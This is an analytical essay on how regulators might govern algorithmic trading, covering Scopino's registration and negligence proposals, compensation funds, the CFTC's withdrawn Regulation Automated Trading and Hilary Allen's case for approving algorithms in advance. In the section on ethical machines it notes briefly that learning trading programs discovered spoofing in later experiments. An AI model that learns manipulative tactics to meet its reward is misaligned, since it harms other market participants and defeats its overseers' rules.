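The gap is smaller than this example suggests, because anyone who uses software to do an intermediary's job, such as soliciting customers or managing their accounts, is still subject to the registration rules. Scopino also notes that a company selling a program that signals when to trade futures counts as a commodity trading advisor, citing the 2000 federal appeals court decision in *CFTC v. Vartuli*.

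He made a similar point in May 2018 at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, where he was the discussant of a paper on regulating AI by the lawyer Matt Scherer (*Papers, Presentations, and Full-Length Session Videos*). According to Wall (2018), an economist at the bank, Scopino described a program that told people when to buy and sell futures. Courts had decided that software doing a trading adviser's job should face the same regulation as the adviser. As machines replaced human decisions in finance, he said, financial regulators were "already on their way to becoming full-blown AI regulators".

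But those rulings do not apply to a firm that trades only its own money, and they do not require anyone to examine the program itself.

### The floor trader precedent

Scopino took his questions from the 124 in the CFTC's September 2013 request for comment. The agency asked whether firms that use automated trading systems should register, perhaps as floor traders, and whether companies that supply the algorithms should too. It also asked how to identify the systems or algorithms behind orders. Scopino answered by looking at how Congress had extended registration in the past.

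Floor traders bought and sold for themselves in the pits of the exchanges. They had no customers to cheat, so for a long time Congress saw no need to register them. In August 1989, prosecutors in Chicago announced indictments of 46 floor brokers and floor traders after an undercover FBI operation. Some of the traders had helped brokers shortchange the brokers' customers. In 1992 Congress made floor traders register.

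Scopino argued that high-frequency firms trading their own money are in a similar position. They have no customers either, but they can manipulate prices, and a faulty program can disrupt the whole market. He thought the floor trader category would suit firms that belong to an exchange, and he wanted registration to cover firms that send orders directly to the exchange under their broker's membership too. If Congress also wanted to include firms without direct access, he preferred creating a new category to stretching the old one. He left the question of whether to exempt small users for the CFTC to study.

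The comparison works well on the question of customers, but less well on what registration would achieve. The traders in the 1989 case were allegedly dishonest, and a background check can keep some dishonest people out, but it does little about an honest firm with a badly designed program. The part of registration that helps with that problem is the duty to supervise.

Scopino saw no need to register companies that sell software for soliciting customers automatically, unless evidence emerged that the sellers themselves had caused fraud or wider risk. He had found no such evidence, and the firms using the software were already regulated.

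### Registering the programmers

Scopino proposed changing two definitions to cover people who write or supervise software, which he thought the CFTC could probably do without Congress. An "associated person" is, broadly, someone who solicits customers for a registrant or supervises people who do. He wanted to add anyone who supervises software that solicits customers. A "principal" is someone with control or influence over a registrant. He wanted to include programmers who create or modify the registrant's trading systems, since a trading adviser that follows a program's decisions depends heavily on whoever wrote it.

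He was following the securities industry's example. In September 2014, the board of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US securities brokers, approved a plan to seek comment on registering people who design algorithmic strategies or supervise their design. FINRA later adopted such a requirement, which took effect in January 2017. Registering programmers is therefore practical, at least when they work for a firm that is already regulated.

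Scopino takes a broader position in the book than he did in 2015. He writes in the preface that Congress "likely will need to" extend regulation to people and firms that develop software for certain kinds of market participant, or gaps may appear. His wording is closer to a forecast than a demand. The extension would include outside developers as well as a registrant's own staff.

According to the CFA Institute review, Scopino's solution is to regulate algo bots as a category of market participant, like floor traders. The firm or the programmer would be the one to register, though, because a bot cannot.

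### An identity for each algorithm

The CFTC had suggested that identifying the system or algorithm behind an order would help exchanges and firms find a malfunctioning program sooner. Scopino supported this and thought it could grow into a "pseudo-registration requirement". Regulators could then deal with the misconduct-prone program he described, because they could test whether a program was competent, require its makers to build in ethical rules, and disqualify it if it proved unfit.

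The practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one program. A trading system may combine many algorithms, and the CFTC asked which of them should carry the identifier and how large a change should require a new one. Scopino left these details for the agency to settle with exchanges and traders, but his plan depends on them. Banning a program is harder than banning a person, because a firm can change a few lines of the program and call it new. Requiring a new identifier for every small change would also separate the program from its past record, but if the identifier never changes, the record may describe a program that no longer behaves the same way.

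Identifying the software would still help an exchange trace a sudden burst of faulty orders, as the CFTC originally intended. Acting against the firm would make more sense as a way to punish repeated misconduct.

### A standard of care, and ethical machines

Scopino considered holding software itself responsible. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White had argued that the law could treat programs as dependent legal persons, a status it gives to companies and children. Chopra and White thought programs could respond to punishment. Scopino doubted this, at least for the foreseeable future, because a program has no money of its own to pay a fine and does not fear one.

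He therefore wanted Congress to make the people and firms responsible for a program liable for negligence, as they might be under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving. To make the standard workable, he thought the CFTC should publish best practices, perhaps with help from the National Futures Association and the industry. These could specify how long to test an algorithm before it trades with real money, how to monitor it, and when to shut it down with a "kill switch". A firm that followed them would not be liable for harm it could not have predicted or prevented.

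Published standards would partly answer Yadav's objection that negligence is hard to apply to automated trading, because a court would no longer have to work out for itself what a careful firm does. But firms that help write the standards have a reason to keep them easy to meet, and regulators would have to update them often.

Scopino also wanted regulators to look at research on building ethical machines. He drew on *Moral Machines*, a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, which describes three approaches:

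- **Explicit rules.** Programmers could tell a trading system that wash trades are illegal and that it must not make them.
- **Learning from experience.** The system could practise in a simulated market that rewards good conduct.
- **A mixture of the two.** Programmers could supply a general principle, such as that futures trades must be competitive, and the system could work out that this rules out prearranged deals.

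He did not choose between the explicit approach and learning, and suggested that the CFTC start a discussion with the industry. The explicit approach is realistic for wash trades, since a computer can check whether the same owner is on both sides. Spoofing is harder because the ban depends on intent. Learning is also risky, as later experiments showed when programs discovered spoofing.

### Paying for a flash crash

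Even a firm that takes reasonable care can cause serious losses. On May 6, 2010, a trader used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. Scopino recounts that the algorithm did not account for price or time and kept placing orders while prices collapsed. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering much of the loss, in what became known as the Flash Crash.

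People still disagreed about the cause of the crash years later. In 2010 the CFTC and SEC had pointed to a single large sell order from a Kansas mutual fund. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in England, of contributing to the crash with spoof orders. According to the publisher's summary of *Flash Events* (2020), Scopino's chapter on such episodes, their causes have at times confounded experts. Uncertainty about the cause makes it difficult to get compensation, because a person who sues for damages normally has to show who caused the loss.

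The lawyer Curtis Karnow had proposed a way around that problem in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He called it the Turing Registry, after the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium based on its risk, which would be higher for more autonomous programs. If a certified program's unpredictable behaviour injured someone, the registry would pay without proof of "proximate cause", the close legal link between an act and an injury that courts usually require. Karnow considered this different from ordinary insurance.

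In 2015, Scopino discussed a similar idea, Chopra and White's suggestion of a register that would insure artificial agents. He said he knew of nobody setting one up, and recommended negligence liability instead. His 2020 book has a section on robot insurance.

The proposal for a market disruption fund came from Yadav, who had published it by October 2015. She wanted exchanges to supervise algorithmic traders more closely and to pay into a fund that would compensate for structural disruptions. One of her reasons was that a trading firm can do more damage than it can pay for, since its own losses can leave it with little money to compensate others. In 2012 Knight Capital meant to send 212 orders to the New York Stock Exchange but sent four million. It lost $460 million in about 45 minutes and came close to collapse.

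Markets Media reports that the fund would first use the reserve of the exchange or trading venue at fault, then the fund's general reserve. If a disruption led to $300 million in valid claims and the exchange had $100 million in its reserve, the general reserve would cover the other $200 million. Yadav compared this to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank customers when a bank fails.

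Scopino's contribution was to connect the two ideas. In his preface, he describes the fund as an existing proposal and argues that it resembles insurance schemes for other fast, complex, automated systems. He does not say there who proposed it, but he almost certainly meant Yadav's fund, because he uses her term for it in the book and thanks her for her advice.

Both schemes would pay victims without first settling who was to blame. They could also encourage recklessness, because firms may take more risks when someone else covers the losses. Yadav acknowledges this. Lior (2022), who discusses the Turing Registry alongside later plans such as a national insurance fund for self-driving cars, lists this "moral hazard" among the disadvantages of insuring AI. One response is for insurers to charge risky firms more, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that tying premiums to safety standards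 would reward responsible developers, much as car insurers give discounts for safe driving. Karnow's premiums could work this way. Yadav's fund would collect from exchanges, so a careless trading firm would pay more only if its exchange passed on the cost.

Flash crashes raise another problem because the money a seller loses at the bottom goes largely to the buyer, whereas a car accident destroys something. If a fund compensated the seller and let the buyer keep the gain, exchanges would be paying for the buyer's gain. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades at absurd prices, as they did after the 2010 crash, but a fund would need clear rules about the remaining losses.

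### Regulation Automated Trading

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which resembled part of what Scopino had recommended that year. It would have required firms that traded their own money with algorithms and had direct electronic access to an exchange to register as floor traders. It also covered testing, monitoring and risk controls. There is no evidence that his article influenced the proposal. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the agency had raised the floor trader idea itself in 2013, in a document Scopino was responding to.

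The most controversial part of the proposal would have required firms to keep their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, in a repository and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret and feared it would be leaked or stolen. They also objected to the cost of the testing, record-keeping and reporting requirements, and argued that the proposal was too rigid for businesses that already had their own controls.

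In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. Staff would need a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners to see the code, and the main requirements would apply only to firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. This did not satisfy the opponents, who included Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who soon became the agency's chairman. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020, four months before Scopino's book came out.

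In its place, the agency adopted the Electronic Trading Risk Principles in December 2020. These require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to every electronic order before it can trade, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The principles do not require trading firms to register or hand over source code. They are closer to Yadav's idea than to Scopino's plan because they give exchanges a larger supervisory role, though they include no compensation fund.

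The CFTC returned to the subject of automation in January 2024, when its staff asked for public comment on AI (Johnson, 2024, *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI*). The staff advisory that followed in December relied on existing rules and did not revive the registration plan. Whether the agency had changed its approach by late 2026 is uncertain.

### Hilary Allen's case for approval in advance

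The dispute over source code may have been unnecessary. Hilary Allen, in *Driverless Finance* (2020), argues that reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. Even a simple program can follow an enormous number of paths, and expert programmers miss bugs in their own work. Regulators could instead test the algorithm and watch how it responds, which would teach them more about its behaviour while letting firms keep their code secret.

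This is a strong reply, particularly for self-learning programs, whose code may reveal little about the tactics they will adopt. But a test covers only the situations the tester thinks of, and a program may keep learning afterwards. Allen also suggests requiring records of how an algorithm reached its decisions, including something like an aircraft's black box, so that regulators could investigate a failure. To address cost, she would adjust such requirements to a firm's size and the harm it could do.

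Scopino concentrated on registering the people and firms behind an algorithm and holding them to a standard of care. Allen, a law professor at American University, would intervene earlier: she wants regulators to approve financial algorithms before firms use them. A firm would have to explain its product and test how it might affect the wider financial system. Allen does not demand proof of safety, which she considers impossible, but she thinks having to justify a product would lead some firms to simplify or abandon it.

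Allen's main concern is financial stability, including a danger that Scopino's negligence standard could easily miss. Suppose 100 firms use well-tested programs that all sell when prices drop by 3%. Each program may be sensible by itself, but together they could turn a small fall into a crash, and a court might find that no firm had been careless. Allen calls this "correlation by algorithm". She proposes "war games" in which algorithms from different firms face a simulated crisis and learn how their reactions affect one another. She recognises that training every program on the same scenarios could make them behave even more alike, so regulators would have to keep changing the exercises.

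Advance approval would be difficult for trading programs that firms revise every few weeks. Regulators would have to decide which changes needed a new review, a problem the identification scheme also had, and a slow decision could delay a useful correction. Allen says she set out to highlight neglected dangers, not to give a balanced account of costs and benefits. She makes a good case for testing how algorithms interact, but she doesn't establish that approving each one would be worth the expense.

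She also expected political resistance in the United States, where policymakers often put innovation ahead of precaution. The CFTC's experience supports that expectation. The agency asked for much less than advance approval and still gave up after almost five years.
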